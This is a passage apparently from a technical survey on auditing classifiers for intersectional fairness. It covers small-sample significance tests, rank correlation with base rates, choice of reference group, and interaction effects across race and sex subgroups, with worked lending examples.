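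Foulds and colleagues propose a more refined model that predicts a subgroup's rate from its attributes and lets the estimate depart from that prediction when the subgroup has enough data. Data on women in general, for example, help to estimate the rate for Black women. On Adult and on COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, the model predicted unseen outcomes better than raw and smoothed counts in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins. But its assumption that attributes predict a subgroup's rate can mislead an audit of crossed groups. In Grid B, only Black women fare badly, and if the data included few of them, the model would pull their estimated rate up towards the rates of white women and Black men.

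Smoothing towards an average gives a reasonable best guess about each subgroup, but it is a poor basis for approving a classifier. In the example above, the subgroup of 5 appears to be 0.08 behind the overall rate, and the subgroup of 50 appears 0.29 behind. A developer who tested 45 more people from the smaller subgroup and found the same rate would get a worse score.

### Testing subgroups one at a time

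An auditor can also leave the rates unadjusted and test whether chance could plausibly explain each gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each subgroup with everyone outside it. When there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the subgroup, it divides the gap by its standard error. Otherwise it starts from a prior that favors no particular rates, simulates many sets of rates that fit the counts, and checks whether the middle 95% of the resulting gaps includes zero.

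They then calculated how badly a classifier would have to treat a subgroup before the test could detect it. A subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 refusals if the classifier refuses 30% of all applicants, and at least 9 if it refuses half. If it refuses 90%, a subgroup of fewer than 35 people can never show significant disadvantage, even if the classifier refuses every member, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance 2.5% of the time, which is about the cutoff for a test of this kind. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range of subgroup sizes below such a minimum a "no-power zone".

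Tests of this kind give more consistent results than a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 random ways. For one small subgroup, a rule that flags gaps above 0.10 reported unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test never did. For a large subgroup in the Adult data, the test detected a gap below the threshold. They also found that no cutoff on the weighted deviation of Kearns and colleagues separated the subgroups with significant gaps from the rest. But that comparison assumes the test's results are correct, so it shows only that the methods disagree.

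The more subgroups an auditor tests, the more gaps are likely to look significant by chance. If a classifier treats 100 subgroups alike, tests at the 5% level will still flag about five of them. An auditor who tests every pair among 48 subgroups should expect about 56 false alarms from 1,128 tests. Standard corrections require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, which makes real gaps harder to detect.

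*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for medical imaging, applies such a correction but runs far fewer tests. It ignores subgroups below a minimum size chosen by the user, and compares each remaining group only with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. Black women would be compared with white men, and white women with Black men. These comparisons can't detect the disparity in Grid C, where Black women and white men both have a TPR of 0.90, while white women and Black men both have 0.60. The gap is zero in both comparisons, and also between women and men and between Black and white applicants, so no amount of data would reveal the disparity.

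### Significant excess

A significance test gives only a yes or a no, and with enough data it will flag a gap of half a percentage point. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the interval around each gap to produce a graded score called the significant excess. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A gap of 0.12 scores 0.03 if its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.21, but 0 if the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.28. The overall score is the average across subgroups.

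The table applies this to the lender's 500 creditworthy applicants, using ordinary large-sample intervals. The classifier refused only 20 of the Black women, few enough to call for the small-sample method, but that method gives almost the same interval.

| | TPR minus everyone else's | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.117 | 0.046 to 0.187 | 0.046 |
| White women | 0.029 | −0.049 to 0.106 | 0 |
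| Black men | −0.100 | −0.198 to −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Black women | −0.200 | −0.341 to −0.059 | 0.059 |

White men and Black women account for nearly all of the 0.027 average, even though the measured gap for Black men is almost as large as that for white men. Black men's rate is less certain because the lender tested half as many of them.

The score removes most noise, but not all. The intervals are not corrected for the number of subgroups, so a few will exclude zero by chance. For the 100 equally treated subgroups of 50, the average significant excess would be about 0.001 by calculation, compared with an average measured gap of about 0.045.

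*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also introduces SAFER, a training method that penalizes a model only for gaps larger than noise could explain. SAFER holds the noise threshold fixed at each training step, so that training cannot reduce the penalty by making the model's rates look more uncertain. A small extra penalty without a threshold keeps training from stalling. The paper compared prediction error on five datasets, using only models whose average significant excess was at most half that of an ordinary model. SAFER had the lowest error on all five, although on German Credit the difference was within the margin of error. On Adult, its log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.383, against 0.411 for the best alternative. German Credit had almost no significant TPR gaps before the penalty was applied, and SAFER kept log loss there at about 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the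 threshold, log loss rose to 0.69, the same as predicting a 50% chance for everyone. These results make a good case against training on noise, but the main comparison selects models by SAFER's own measure of fairness.

### When zero means too little data

A significant excess of zero can mean that the classifier treats a subgroup like everyone else, or that the auditor tested too few people to tell. Suppose the lender had tested 100 creditworthy applicants instead of 500 and found the same four TPRs, with the classifier approving 6 of 10 Black women. The intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide, and all of them would contain zero. The average significant excess would fall from 0.027 to a perfect score of 0, while the maximum gap would still be 0.25.

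Significance tests can easily miss real gaps of a worrying size when a subgroup is small. If a subgroup's true TPR is 0.70 and everyone else's is 0.80, an auditor with data on 50 creditworthy members of the subgroup will find a significant gap only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 165 creditworthy members, and detecting a gap of 0.05 as reliably requires nearly 600. These calculations assume plenty of data on everyone else and no correction for multiple tests, so a real audit would often need more.

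SAFER's success on German Credit is open to the same doubt. The average subgroup in the training data had about 11 people with a positive label, so the lack of significant gaps is weak evidence that the original model was fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup can go undetected, and that SAFER then does nothing to reduce it. Significant excess therefore fails the standard on data collection. It arguably also fails the standard on equal treatment, because a gap has to be larger to count in a small subgroup.

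Himmelreich and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of two tests that they designed themselves. Both tests ask whether performance is good enough in every subgroup, not whether it is equal. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and looks for proof that some subgroup falls below the required level. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and requires proof that every subgroup reaches the level. For a subgroup with rate r and n people, the optimist uses the upper limit of an interval and the pessimist the lower one:

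r ± 1.64 √[r(1 − r)/n]

The model's score is the smallest of these limits across subgroups. For the lender, Black women determine both scores.

| Creditworthy applicants tested | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

If the required TPR were 0.80, the optimist would accept the classifier after testing 100 applicants but reject it after testing 500 with the same rates. As Himmelreich and colleagues put it, the optimist's test can encourage a developer to "look the other way". The pessimist's test gives a developer a reason to collect more data, because a larger sample narrows the interval and raises the lower limit.

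In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, the optimist's score nevertheless tended to rise with more data, which they take as a sign that the perverse incentive may not matter much in practice. But they retrained the model on the larger samples, which usually improved it. An outside auditor who collects more data about a finished product doesn't improve the product, so the incentive remains.

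The choice between the two tests determines who is disadvantaged when data are missing. The optimist's test disadvantages members of the small subgroup, who have to accept a classifier that nobody has shown to work for them. The court put Moore in this position because there were too few Black women at Hughes Helicopters for a shortfall to count as proof. The pessimist's test disadvantages the developer, who may be unable to get approval for a good classifier because a subgroup is rare. Himmelreich and colleagues think the risks of the application should decide which test to use. That seems right, because demanding proof is reasonable for a tool that helps diagnose cancer and harder to justify for one that sorts spam.

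The pessimist's formula needs correcting before anyone uses it. If a subgroup has one member and the classifier is right about that person, then r is 1, the square root is 0 and the lower limit is 1, so the subgroup passes. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates, avoids this. For one correct decision out of one, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.21 to 1.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by planning the sample. If the lender tested 125 creditworthy applicants from each subgroup, instead of 200 white men and 50 Black women, the standard error for Black women would fall from 0.069 to 0.044, while the one for white men would rise only from 0.025 to 0.032. Buolamwini and Gebru followed the same principle when they chose parliaments with enough darker-skinned women. This isn't always possible, because some subgroups are very small and collecting sensitive data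 intrudes on people's privacy. For those subgroups, the auditor should report the result as undetermined and state the smallest gap the data could have revealed.

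## Checking which groups come out worst

Once an auditor has tested enough people to trust the subgroup rates, the next task is to identify the subgroups that fare worst. The maximum gap does not show which ones they are.

### Signed gaps

The simplest remedy is to keep the sign. A signed gap is one subgroup's rate minus another's, in an order that the auditor fixes in advance:

signed gap = r_g − r_h

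A negative number then always means that subgroup g is behind, so a developer who overcorrects will see the sign change.

Signed gaps can also show whether a disadvantage runs in the same direction in every group. In the bar exam data, women's TPR was higher than men's by 1.7 percentage points among Asian students, 2.7 among Black students, 2.0 among Hispanic students and 1.1 among white students. Ghosh and colleagues write that women's advantage reverses for certain subgroups once race is added, but it doesn't reverse within any race.

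Some measures use the sign of a subgroup's gap but leave it out of the final score. With the significant excess from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, for example, white men's lead and Black women's shortfall both raise the lender's average. An auditor who reports that average should therefore print each subgroup's sign beside its score.

### Ranks and Kendall's tau

With 48 subgroups there are 1,128 signed gaps, too many to read. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting one or two short facts alongside the maximum gap instead. An auditor can rank the subgroups by TPR and report where those with the highest and lowest base rates fall in the ranking. When there are many subgroups, the auditor can measure how closely the full TPR ranking follows the base-rate ranking.

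The measure they use is Kendall's τ, which appeared earlier as a way to compare rankings of classifiers. Here it compares two rankings of the same K subgroups:

τ = (C − D) / [K(K − 1)/2]

C is the number of pairs in which the subgroup with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR, and D is the number in which it has the lower TPR. τ is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

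| | Base rate | TPR, first classifier | TPR, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| White women | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Black men | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Black women | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For the first classifier, white men have a higher base rate and a higher TPR than each of the other three subgroups, so those three pairs are in the same order on both measures. White women have a higher base rate than Black men but a lower TPR, so that pair is in opposite orders. Black women are below white women and Black men on both measures, which adds two more pairs in the same order. So C is 5, D is 1, and τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. For the second classifier, only the pair of white women and Black men is in the same order, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

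The maximum gap is 0.30 for both classifiers. The variance and the sum of pairwise gaps are also equal, because the two columns contain the same four TPRs.

Kendall's τ can also distinguish Grids C and D, which tied on every summary that ignored the labels. With the base rates above, and counting tied pairs as neither concordant nor discordant, τ is 0 for Grid C and 0.67 for Grid D. A pure sex gap against women would give 0.33, and the same gap against men would give −0.33. Common statistical software adjusts for ties and would give 0.82 for Grid D, so an auditor should state which version the report uses.

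### The census experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 2018 US Census data from California. They trained a small neural network as a baseline and compared it with five fairness algorithms, running each five times with different random splits of the data. They calculated TPR without a threshold, as the average score, between 0 and 1, that a model gives to people whose true label is positive.

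The reweighting algorithm gives a subgroup's positive training examples less weight if the subgroup's TPR is above the overall rate, and more if it is below. The cost-sensitive method trains a sequence of classifiers with changing penalties for errors. The log-ratio method adapts the differential fairness of Foulds and colleagues into a training penalty on TPRs. The mixture method combines several simple models. The game method, from Kearns and colleagues, alternates between training a classifier and searching for groups that it treats unfairly.

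The table shows the results of predicting income for four subgroups defined by race and sex. Rank 1 is the highest TPR and rank 4 the lowest, averaged over the five runs.

| | Maximum gap (points) | Average rank, lowest base rate | Average rank, highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost-sensitive | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Log-ratio | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
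| Mixture | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Game | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The game method gives better evidence than reweighting that a hierarchy can persist when the maximum gap shrinks. It halved the gap, but in every run the subgroup with the lowest base rate came last and the one with the highest came first. Reweighting cut the gap by four-fifths, and the subgroup with the lowest base rate still ranked below the one with the highest on average. But if the ranks had been random, a difference of at least 1.4 between their average ranks would have occurred about one time in ten, even with five independent runs.

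Further experiments used more subgroups and measured rank correlation with Kendall's τ. When Wang and colleagues crossed race with disability to predict income, the game method had the smallest maximum gap, but reweighting had the lowest rank correlation between base rates and TPRs. A developer choosing the fairest algorithm would pick a different one under each measure. The correlation was statistically significant for five of the six models. Across the experiments, reweighting and the cost-sensitive method tended to follow the base rates less closely than the mixture and game methods did.

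Few researchers seem to have used the rank correlation since 2022, and independent replications are hard to find. Monnier and colleagues cite the paper, but their taxonomy of summaries includes no measure of rank or of which subgroup is behind. A related measure for two groups has been used more. *Bias in Bios* (2019) studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from their online biographies. For each occupation, it subtracted men's TPR from women's, then correlated this signed gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for three ways of representing the text, and still between 0.71 and 0.74 after first names, pronouns and titles were removed. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used the same correlation for TPRs and extended it to false positive rates and precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

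### Why TPRs tend to follow base rates

A classifier can produce this pattern even when it applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose a lender's scores are accurate, so that 80% of applicants who score 0.8 would repay and 20% of those who score 0.2 would, whatever their race or sex. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Of 100 white men, 50 score 0.8 and 50 score 0.2, while of 100 Black women, 20 score 0.8 and 80 score 0.2.

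Among the white men, 40 of the high scorers and 10 of the low scorers would repay, so the base rate is 50%. The lender approves 40 of the 50 who would repay, which gives a TPR of 0.80. Among the Black women, 16 high scorers and 16 low scorers would repay, so the base rate is 32% and the TPR is 16/32, or 0.50. The TPR gap is 0.30, even though the scores are accurate and the lender uses the same threshold for both groups.

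Removing the threshold doesn't remove the pattern. If a subgroup's scores are accurate and have mean μ and variance σ², the average score among its creditworthy members is

μ + σ²/μ

This is 0.68 for the white men and 0.50 for the Black women. The first term is the base rate, which helps explain why the thresholdless TPRs of Wang and colleagues tended to follow it.

Because of the second term, the pattern is only a tendency. If 40 of the Black women scored 0.8 and 60 scored 0, and the scores were still accurate, their base rate would again be 32%. But the lender would approve all 32 who would repay, so their TPR would be 1. A subgroup can have a low base rate and a high TPR if the lender's information separates the people who would repay from those who wouldn't well enough.

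*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes from examples like this that unequal error rates are a poor test of discrimination. In its view, the better test is whether the lender applies the same standard to everyone at the margin. If the lender changed thresholds to equalize the TPRs, it would approve some Black women who score 0.2, most of whom would default, and refuse white men with the same score.

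That is a strong objection to treating a high τ as proof of discrimination, but the disparity can still do harm. In the example, a creditworthy Black woman is two and a half times as likely to be refused as a creditworthy white man. Her subgroup's low base rate may reflect earlier discrimination, and the lender may have collected information that predicts repayment better for white men. Better information could raise her chances of approval without a separate threshold for her subgroup.

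The argument also assumes that equal scores mean equal risk, which an auditor can check. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* found that in Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women who scored seven were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored five, so a single cutoff was stricter on women. So after finding a high τ, the lender's auditor should compare the repayment rates of subgroups at the same score. Different rates would mean that the scores are wrong for at least one subgroup. If the rates match, the remaining dispute is about the base rates and the information behind the scores.

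### How small disadvantages accumulate

The small gaps that Wang and colleagues warn about can compound. Suppose someone has to pass five automated screenings to get a job, and each has a TPR of 0.90 for white men and 0.85 for Black women. If the screenings err independently, a qualified white man passes all five with probability 0.90⁵ = 0.59, and a qualified Black woman with probability 0.85⁵ = 0.44. The maximum gap at each stage is 0.05, but the gap after all five is 0.15. If Black women were behind at only one stage, their probability of passing all five would be 0.56 and the final gap would be 0.03.

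A single classifier can also make an existing imbalance worse. In the biographies that *Bias in Bios* analysed, 14.6% of surgeons were women. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The share of women among the surgeons it identified was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter using the classifier would start from a pool that was 11.6% female. An underrepresented group's share always falls this way if its TPR is lower. If each round drew only on the people identified in the previous one, and the TPRs stayed the same, women's share would be about 4% after five rounds. *Bias in Bios* ran a similar simulation for ten rounds, letting the gap change with women's share, and the imbalances grew over time. Real professions also gain members in other ways, so the simulation illustrates how an imbalance can compound but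 does not predict women's future share of surgeons.

Subgroup ranks don't show whether the same individuals are wrongly rejected each time. Suppose three lenders each have a TPR of 0.60 for Black women. If they all use the same model and data, all three refuse the same 40% of creditworthy Black women. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.4³, or 6.4%. The ranks, τ and maximum gap can be identical in both cases. Separate companies that train on the same data may make similar mistakes, so having many vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors. To measure this harm, an auditor would need to run the same applicants through several systems and count how many are refused by all of them.

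### What ranks miss

Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps. TPRs of 0.804, 0.803, 0.802 and 0.801, in the same order as the base rates, give a τ of 1. The first classifier in the table above has a τ of 0.67, although its TPR is 0.30 lower for Black women than for white men. A developer who selected models by τ alone would choose this harmful classifier over the nearly equal one.

When gaps are this small, the ranking is mostly noise. With 100 creditworthy applicants in each subgroup and TPRs near 0.80, each rate has a standard error of 0.04, forty times the difference between neighbouring rates in that example. A new sample could easily reverse the ranking. An auditor should therefore report ranks together with signed gaps and their intervals, and treat subgroups as tied if the data can't separate them.

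Testing whether τ differs from zero requires enough subgroups as well as enough people. Four subgroups can be ordered in 24 ways, and only one order matches that of the base rates and one reverses it. The smallest possible two-sided p-value in a single run is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. With five subgroups, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gives a p-value below 0.05. With eight, τ must be at least 0.64 or at most -0.64.

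Wang and colleagues used more than four subgroups for these tests and combined the p-values from repeated runs with Fisher's method. For m runs, it calculates

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The method assumes that the runs are independent. Five runs with p-values of 0.083 would combine to about 0.006, so a result that could never be significant once becomes highly significant on repetition. But different random splits of one dataset reuse many of the same people, and the subgroups' base rates hardly change. Repeated runs show that a ranking survives a new split or random seed. They add much less evidence that it would hold in another population, which researchers could test with census data from other states.

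The subgroups are not independent of each other either. Suppose disability and two other binary attributes produce eight subgroups, and disability lowers both the base rate and the TPR while the other attributes have no effect. The 16 pairs of subgroups that differ on disability will be in the same order in both rankings. Even if the other 12 pairs are split evenly between the same order and the opposite order, τ will be 16/28, or 0.57. A high τ can therefore come from one attribute and does not necessarily mean that every step in the ranking reflects a social hierarchy.

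The base rate is also an imperfect stand-in for social advantage. Wang and colleagues treated every positive label as desirable, including a commute of more than 20 minutes, and they acknowledge that this is contrived. On COMPAS, the positive label is reoffending, so a subgroup with a high base rate and a high TPR isn't being favored. An auditor checking whether a classifier follows an existing hierarchy may do better to rank the subgroups by income or past exclusion from the service.

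### Choosing a reference group

Computing a signed gap requires a reference value to subtract, and the choice of that value can change which groups appear to be behind. The table uses the first classifier from the earlier example and assumes that each subgroup has the same number of creditworthy applicants.

| Compared with | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
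| White men | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Everyone outside the subgroup | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| Black women | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.25 | 0 |

White women's TPR is 0.10 below white men's but slightly above the average for everyone else, because Black women's low TPR pulls that average down. Reporting only that white women are "ahead" would mislead anyone who wanted to know about sex discrimination among white applicants.

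Machine learning researchers who choose a fixed reference group often choose white men. This is practical because white men are often the largest subgroup, and noise in the reference group's rate affects every gap. For the earlier lender with 500 creditworthy applicants, the standard error of white women's gap is 0.041 when measured from white men and 0.077 when measured from the much smaller group of Black women.

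The objection to this habit is that it can make white men seem the norm. The sociologists Johfre and Freese, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argue that this can happen even when researchers choose a dominant group only by convention. Their guidelines for choosing more deliberately include considering whether one category is defined as the negation of another.

White men are not always the best-served subgroup, either. In the bar exam data, Asian women had the highest TPR, 1.3 points above white men, so measuring shortfalls from white men would understate how far other subgroups fell below the highest rate. New York's hiring rules avoid this by using the category with the highest selection rate as the reference, but that category can change between audits, which makes a subgroup's gap harder to track over time.

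The best reference group depends on the question. Wang and colleagues point to research that compares Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers. A lender investigating the treatment of Black women could compare them with white women, who differ from them only in race, and with Black men, who differ only in sex. For the first classifier, the gap is −0.20 with white women and −0.25 with Black men.

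## Separating added disadvantages from interaction

A lender can compare Black women with white women and with Black men and still not know whether the disadvantages of race and sex simply add up or whether the combination has an effect of its own. To find out, the lender needs the rates of all four subgroups. With r standing for the TPR,

interaction = r(Black women) − r(Black men) − r(white women) + r(white men)

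The interaction equals the sex gap among Black applicants minus the sex gap among white applicants. If women are 0.15 behind men in both races, the interaction is 0. A negative interaction means Black women do worse than they would if the two separate disadvantages simply added up, and a positive one means they do better.

In Grid A the interaction is 0.60 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.90 = 0. In Grid B it is −0.30, because white women and Black men have the same TPR as white men, while Black women's TPR is 0.30 lower. In Grid C it is 0.60. White women and Black men each have a TPR 0.30 below that of white men, so adding the two differences predicts a TPR of 0.30 for Black women, but their TPR is 0.90. In Grid D the interaction is 0.

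The interaction also lets an auditor divide up the variance of the subgroup rates. Let R be the average rate of the two white subgroups minus that of the two Black subgroups, S the same difference between men and women, and I the interaction. If all four subgroups count equally,

variance = R²/4 + S²/4 + I²/16

| | Interaction | Share from race | Share from sex | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
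| Grid A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Grid B | −0.30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Grid C | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | all |
| Grid D | 0 | all | 0 | 0 |

Grids C and D have the same variance, 0.0225, but in C it all comes from the interaction and in D it all comes from race.

In Grid B, only Black women have a low rate, yet race and sex account for two-thirds of the variance. The low rate for Black women pulls down the average for all women and the average for all Black applicants, so part of their loss appears as a race gap and part as a sex gap. The variance shares are calculated correctly, but they don't identify what caused the disadvantage.

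The face-classification results from *Gender Shades* have the same feature. Their base metric is the error rate, so a positive interaction means more errors than the separate disadvantages would add up to.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate for darker women, predicted by addition | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| Actual error rate for darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Interaction, in percentage points | 13.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 |
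| Share of variance from interaction | 16% | 26% | 9% |

Face++ and IBM had almost equal maximum gaps, but the interaction was nearly twice as large for Face++. Even for Face++, the interaction accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. An auditor who reports a share of variance should therefore also report the size of the interaction and the rate expected if the disadvantages only added together.

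An interaction can also exist where a marginal gap is close to zero. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained models to predict the risk scores of defendants in the COMPAS data. The models' average error hardly differed by race overall, but it did differ by race among women.

Interactions are harder to estimate than gaps because they combine the noise in four rates. In a table with equal subgroups and similar rates, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a marginal gap, so detecting one takes four times as many people as detecting a marginal gap of the same size. For the lender with 500 creditworthy applicants and TPRs of 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the interaction is −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.13. The data are consistent with additive disadvantages, with a substantial extra loss for Black women, or with a smaller loss than addition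 predicts.

### Three or more attributes

With a third attribute, such as age, the auditor can compute the interaction between race and sex separately for young and old applicants. The difference between those two numbers is the three-way interaction. In an earlier example, eight subgroups have TPRs of 0.90 or 0.60, and changing any one attribute switches the rate. The race-sex interaction is 0.60 in one age group and −0.60 in the other, so it averages 0. All the marginal gaps and two-way interactions are 0, and the three-way interaction accounts for all the variance.

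Marginal effects also explain less of an isolated subgroup's disadvantage as more attributes are crossed. If n binary attributes define 2ⁿ equally weighted subgroups, and one has a TPR of 0.60 while all the others have 0.90, marginal effects account for n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance in TPR across subgroups. That is 67% with two attributes, 43% with three and 16% with five.

Sampling noise spreads over the same terms. If a classifier treats everyone alike, noise puts on average a third of the variance into the interaction when there are two attributes, and 84% into interactions when there are five. An auditor who crosses five attributes and finds that most of the variance is interaction may therefore have found only noise.

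### How the choice of scale changes the answer

The measure of interaction used so far is based on adding disadvantages as differences between probabilities. Many statistical models add them in log-odds instead. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

In Grid A, white men have odds of 9 to 1, while white women and Black men have odds of 3 to 1. Being a woman and being Black therefore each divide the odds by 3. If these effects simply added up in log-odds, being both would divide the odds by 9, giving Black women odds of 1 to 1 and a TPR of 0.50. Their actual TPR is 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The interaction in log-odds is ln 1.5, or 0.41, so Black women do better than they would if the effects only added up.

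Ratios give two more answers.

| How disadvantages combine | Predicted TPR for Black women in Grid A | Actual TPR of 0.60 is |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in TPR add | 0.60 | as predicted |
| Log-odds add | 0.50 | better |
| Ratios of TPRs multiply | 0.625 | worse |
| Ratios of miss rates multiply | 0.375 | better |

The four predictions use the same three rates, and more data would not reconcile them. Predictions also disagree when the numbers are real. In the bar exam data, the miss rate was 6.53% for Black men, 0.38% for white women and 1.49% for white men. Adding differences predicts 5.42% for Black women, and multiplying ratios predicts 1.67%. Their actual rate was 3.87%, which is better than the additive prediction and worse than the multiplicative one.

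Changing the scale doesn't affect every pattern in this way. In Grid B, the interaction is the value for 0.60 minus the value for 0.90 on any scale, so it stays negative as long as the scale gives higher TPRs higher values. By the same reasoning, the interaction stays positive in Grid C and 0 in Grid D. An auditor can therefore compute the interaction on two or three scales and check whether its sign stays the same.

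When the sign does change, the auditor needs a reason for preferring one scale. Differences in probability suit questions about how many people a disadvantage affects. In Grid A, closing the sex gap would spare 15 of every 100 creditworthy women a refusal, among both white and Black women. Log-odds suit questions about how a model works inside, because logistic regression, a common type of classifier, adds its effects on that scale. A logistic regression with no interaction term could produce TPRs of 0.90, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, and an auditor working in probabilities would still find an interaction of −0.10. Probabilities are usually the better choice for deciding who needs a remedy.

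### Testing whether fairness metrics detect interaction

Kanubala and Valera base their four legal categories on the gender gap, the race gap and the interaction, all measured in probabilities.

| | Gender gap | Race gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | one of the two gaps is nonzero | | 0 |
| Multiple | nonzero | nonzero | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | nonzero |
| Compounded | nonzero | nonzero | nonzero |

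They treat the remaining case, an interaction with only one marginal gap, as a special form of compounded discrimination. Their formula requires the rates of all four subgroups, but one of their own examples has only three. In that example, a hiring study, employers invited women with Turkish names to interviews less often than women with German names, and invited women with Turkish names who wore headscarves even less often. The study had no group of women with German names and headscarves, so an auditor can't tell whether the two disadvantages interact or add.

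Kanubala and Valera simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, one without bias and one for each kind of discrimination. Gender and race were set by independent coin flips. Each applicant also had an education level, an income, savings, and a loan amount and duration. A rule combined these with gender and race to approve or refuse the loan, and three coefficients set the strength of the direct effects.

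| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender × race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

They then applied four metrics to the loan decisions. Demographic disparity is 1 minus the lowest approval rate divided by the highest. "Slift" and "elift" also use ratios. Slift compares subgroups with each other, as differential fairness does, and elift compares each subgroup with the overall rate. Subgroup unfairness is the weighted deviation defined by Kearns and colleagues. All four metrics scored the unbiased data lowest, then the single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded datasets, in that order. Because each metric keeps only the most extreme ratio or deviation, its score rises with either kind of bias and doesn't show which kind is present. But the design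 can't support the further conclusion that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias.

One problem is that they code men and white people as 0, and women and Black people as 1, so gender × race is 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else. Their intersectional dataset therefore singles out Black women, like Grid B, and has both a gender gap and a race gap, so it is compounded by their own definition. If they had coded the attributes as −1 and 1 instead, the product would have been 1 for white men and Black women and −1 for the other two subgroups, as in Grid C, and both marginal gaps would have been zero.

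The datasets also differ in how much disparity they contain. A coefficient of 2.00 doesn't correspond to any fixed gap in approvals, because the coefficients act inside a non-linear rule and the simulation also lets gender and race influence education, income and the loan itself. The single-axis dataset had a coefficient of 2.00 but scored below the multiple dataset, whose coefficients sum to 1.75. A fair comparison would hold the maximum gap constant, as Grids A and B do. Treating their values as approval rates gives the following scores.

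| | Grid A, additive | Grid B, only Black women affected |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Slift (log ratio) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Elift (log ratio) | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Subgroup unfairness | 0.038 | 0.056 |

The two grids score the same on two of the metrics, and the grid with the interaction scores higher on the other two. The apparent preference for additive bias therefore comes from the datasets, not from the metrics.

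Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. An unbiased dataset with the lowest score therefore gets a 0 even if its original score was well above 0, so the chart can't confirm that the metrics avoid false alarms. Rescaling also makes the scores run from 0 to 1 as either kind of bias grows stronger, however steeply the original scores rose. When they trained a logistic regression classifier on three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest, demographic disparity and the false-positive measure were above zero even for the unbiased data. Sampling noise could explain this, because both measures depend on extreme subgroup rates. Each dataset was a single random draw, so the results include no estimate of that noise.

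### Measuring distance from an additive prediction

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search many subgroups for interactions when auditing language models. They object to the common practice of calling a combination of identities intersectional if it fares worse than each identity alone, because a combination can pass this test when the separate disadvantages only add up and don't interact.

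Suppose a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is three points from a Hindu man on one scale and four on the other, so the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is larger than either single-attribute gap, even though the attributes don't interact. The same problem arises with a single rate. In Grid A, Black women are 0.15 below the overall TPR, while women and Black applicants are each 0.075 below it, so the common test would flag Black women even though the interaction is zero.

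Rahul and colleagues instead fit a regression with no interaction terms, in which each value of each attribute has its own effect. The additive residual distance measures how far a subgroup's average result is from the regression's prediction. Their null hypothesis is that this distance is zero apart from noise, but it allows race, sex or any other attribute to have an effect of any size. Earlier audits commonly tested the hypothesis that identity has no effect, which a real race gap alone is enough to reject.

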